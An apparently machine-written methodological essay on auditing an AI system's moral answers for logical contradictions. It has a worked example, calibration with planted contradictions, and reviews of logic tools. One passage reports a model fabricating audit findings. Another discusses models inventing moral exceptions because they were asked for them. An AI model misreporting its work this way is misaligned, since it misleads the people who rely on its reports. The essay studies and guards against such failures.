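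8. **Report a contradiction as firm only if it survives every defensible translation.** A translation is defensible if it fits the words and the system hasn't rejected it. Any premise that the auditor adds must be true by the meaning of the words, part of the stated facts, or something the system accepts. If the contradiction appears under some translations and not others, the report should say which choice it depends on.

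The auditor rarely has to test every combination of translations. If the classical formula $\varphi_s$ implies a weaker one $\varphi_w$, any contradiction that follows from the weaker formula also follows from the stronger:

$$\text{if } \varphi_s \vdash \varphi_w \text{ and } \Sigma \cup \{\varphi_w\} \vdash \bot, \text{ then } \Sigma \cup \{\varphi_s\} \vdash \bot.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the set of other premises and $\bot$ is a contradiction. The auditor can therefore start with the weakest defensible version of each answer. When neither of two versions implies the other, the auditor needs to test both.

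### Six answers, from interview to report

Suppose an auditor collects these answers, which are invented.

| Answer | What the system added when asked |
|---|---|
| 1. Lying is wrong. | Normally, not always. A lie that protects someone from serious harm is an exception. |
| 2. You should protect people from serious harm. | This is one consideration among others. |
| 3. It is wrong for a doctor to reveal a diagnosis without the patient's consent. | Always. There are no exceptions. |
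| 4. Ana's lie to the attacker was not wrong. | It gave the same verdict in five separate conversations. |
| 5. The dealer's lie about the brakes was wrong. | It gave the same verdict in five separate conversations. |
| 6. The doctor who told a patient's wife about his infection did nothing wrong. | It gave the same verdict five times, and meant that the doctor acted rightly, not that she had an excuse. |

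In the doctor's case, the patient could have infected his wife and had expressly told the doctor not to tell her.

An auditor who hastily translated answers 1 and 3 as rules without exceptions would report two contradictions, one about Ana and one about the doctor. The auditor might report a third by treating answer 2 as a strict duty, which the doctor could fulfil only by revealing the diagnosis.

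The careful auditor shows the system three versions of answer 1. The system rejects "Every lie is wrong, without exception" but accepts "Lies are normally wrong" and "Every lie has something against it", neither of which contradicts the verdict on Ana's lie. For answer 3, the system accepts only "Revealing a diagnosis without consent is wrong overall, without exception".

Let $l$ mean "the act is a lie", $h$ "it protects someone from serious harm", $r$ "it reveals a diagnosis without consent", $w$ "it is wrong" and $f$ "something counts in its favour". With the "normally" version of answer 1, the rules are

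$$l \Rightarrow w, \qquad l \wedge h \Rightarrow \neg w, \qquad h \rightarrow f, \qquad r \rightarrow w.$$

The system's general statements pass the tolerance test, so they are consistent with each other. The dealer's lie and Ana's lie again satisfy the first two rules in turn. Ana's lie also satisfies $h \rightarrow f$, and a doctor who wrongly gossips about a patient satisfies $r \rightarrow w$.

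The auditor then adds the verdicts. Let $e$ be the doctor's disclosure to the wife.

1. $r(e) \rightarrow w(e)$, from answer 3.
2. $r(e)$, from the facts of the case.
3. $w(e)$, from lines 1 and 2.
4. $\neg w(e)$, from answer 6, which contradicts line 3.

The auditor still has to choose a translation of "consent", which could cover only what a patient actually agrees to or also what a doctor may reasonably presume. This patient refused, so he did not consent in either sense, and the contradiction remains. The final report could read as follows.

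> The audit found a firm contradiction on medical confidentiality. The system stated that revealing a diagnosis without consent is always wrong and named no exceptions, but it also judged that a doctor who did this against the patient's express refusal acted rightly. The contradiction holds on both readings of "consent" and requires no premise beyond the stated facts. The audit found no contradiction on lying. The verdict on Ana's lie would contradict "Every lie is wrong", but the system rejected that statement and named the relevant exception in a conversation that did not mention her case.

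If the auditor shows the system this result, the system may reply that it meant "almost always". That reply changes its earlier answer but doesn't show that the translation was wrong, because the system had rejected "normally" when it had no verdict to defend.

### Calibration with planted contradictions

The calculation about 1,000 pairs assumed that the auditor knew how often the checker goes wrong. To estimate this, the auditor can write some sets of answers that contain a contradiction and some that are consistent, mix them with the real ones, and run the whole procedure without telling the translators which are which. The consistent sets need to include difficult material, such as rules with exceptions, hedged answers and conflicting duties, or the false-alarm rate will look too low.

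*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a reported rate with these estimates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.14 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.05.$$

This recovers the true rate of 5%, although it can't identify which of the 140 findings are real. The correction is also sensitive to small errors in $q_0$. An auditor who estimated $q_0$ as 87% instead of 90% would get a conflict rate of about 1.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak checker. Estimating $q_0$ well takes many consistent sets. A checker with a false-alarm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them without a mistake, so even a perfect score on 300 sets barely supports a claim that the rate is below 1%.

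The planted contradictions need checking too. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), two expert annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 generated contradictions of the type the paper calls conditional. The paper takes this as evidence that the contradictions were subtle, but some of them may not have been contradictions. An auditor can avoid this doubt by writing out a derivation for each one.

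Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers to test Gemini 3.0 Pro as an auditor. When the model examined papers one at a time or in two small batches, it found 21 of 36 errors, including 6 of the 12 that reversed a claim's meaning, such as "robust" changed to "fragile". In six larger batches it found only 4 of 144, and it reported errors that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues blame batch size, but the larger batches held eight papers each, and the model had done well on a batch of seven. They acknowledge that the model may instead have failed to retrieve the papers, which it had to fetch from web addresses.

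An auditor can guard against invented findings by requiring each finding to quote the answers it relies on and using a program to check that the quotations are exact. If the auditor tests the checker with planted contradictions, a flag that matches none of them still needs review, because it may be a real error that was already there. Planted contradictions are likely to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so the checker may catch fewer in a real audit.

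### Tools that can do part of the work

In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo added "ought" to a Nute-style defeasible logic and implemented it in Prolog, a logic programming language. They tried it on two cases.

The first used simplified Covid-19 rules, under which people ought to get vaccinated and wear a mask, with exceptions for medical reasons, and unvaccinated people ought to stay away from work and the pub. For key workers, a defeater rule blocks the duty to stay away from work. Ms L. and Ms C. are both unvaccinated, but Ms C. is a key worker with a medical reason not to have the vaccine. The program derived that both ought to wear masks and avoid the pub, but only Ms L. ought to get vaccinated and stay away from work.

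In the second case, Mrs A., an 88-year-old with severe anaemia, refuses an examination that could lead to life-saving treatment. Before her refusal is entered, the program recommends obtaining consent, examining her, treating her and consulting her next of kin. Entering the refusal does not change these recommendations, because one rule treats anaemia as a reason to doubt her capacity to decide. When a living will also records her refusal, the program makes no recommendations.

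Dennis and Perea del Olmo value the ability to add an exception without rewriting the general rule, but they report that the program couldn't represent that the doctor must obtain consent before the examination. It also couldn't infer that a government ought to introduce vaccine passports from the government's duty to enable travel and the fact that passports would help.

An auditor who looks only at the logic's conclusions may also miss a clash between rules, because the logic is designed not to imply that someone both ought and ought not to do the same thing. Another problem is that the rule for patients who lack capacity implies that the patient did *not* refuse, when the natural claim is that her refusal doesn't count. In an audit, that translation could contradict the fact that she refused.

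More recent tools use language models to write the rules. One of them, ABDA-NL (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026), is close to what an auditor needs for marking and confirming rules. A language model proposes a formal rule, and fixed templates display strict rules with "necessarily" and defeasible ones with "normally". The user must approve the rule before a separate program works out the consequences without a language model. Bowers and colleagues note that two runs may translate the same request differently. The tool can also represent an attack on one particular rule. In its example of a lawsuit over a baseball, under one rule a man's testimony shows that he controlled the ball, but the inconsistency of that testimony undercuts the rule. An auditor could represent cancelled duties in the same way.

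In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate problems into answer set programming, in which a rule can say that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin. They compared this with translation for a classical solver. On problems that required default reasoning, five models averaged 92.9% with answer set programming when a conclusion had to hold in every solution and 84.3% when it had to hold in at least one. With the classical solver, they averaged 35.8% and 35.0%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the choice of logic matters when rules have exceptions.

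The system's results are weaker evidence that models can judge translations. In a version with a short reference guide, each model decided when its own program was correct, and the share of accepted results that were wrong ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3. On three sets of puzzles, revision reduced the number of programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18, but the number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127.

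*LOGicalThought* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a model writes facts, rules and explicit priorities for a reasoner called ErgoAI.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) comes closer to moral questions, since 47 of its 103 test cases use patterns typical of bioethics. In one, a patient confused by fever refuses a life-saving treatment, and the confusion undercuts the usual reason to respect a refusal. A theorem prover checks whether the model's explanation implies its conclusion, and if not, the model revises the explanation. GPT-4o succeeded in 78% of cases with standard deontic logic, the best result of any combination. An auditor would have to turn off the revision step, because a revised explanation may contain premises that the system never stated.

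### What the procedure costs

The six-answer audit needs at least thirty questions. Each of the three general answers needs five questions (the statement, its strength, the reverse question, the exceptions and the choice between versions), and each of the three verdicts needs five repetitions. Auditors can save effort by running a quick check first and using the full procedure only on the answers it flags, but they will miss any inconsistency the quick check misses.

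The procedure also relies on the auditor's judgement about which translations are defensible. An auditor who accepts far-fetched translations will never report a firm contradiction, and one who accepts too few will report spurious ones. Others can challenge these decisions if the auditor writes down the criteria before seeing the verdicts and publishes the rejected translations.

The hardest problem is that a model may invent exceptions because the auditor asked for them. Parekh and colleagues' model similarly reported absurdities of the kind it had been told to look for, though it was not asked about moral rules. To guard against this, an auditor can include rules that hardly anyone thinks have exceptions, such as the rule against torturing babies for fun, and see whether the model supplies some anyway. The auditor can also ask again in new conversations and use matched cases to test any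 exceptions that recur. *ABD* (2026), a benchmark in which models propose exception rules and a solver checks them, favours valid rules that make as few things exceptional as possible. An auditor could apply the same preference to moral exceptions, but only as a guide, since a speaker may sincerely believe in many exceptions.
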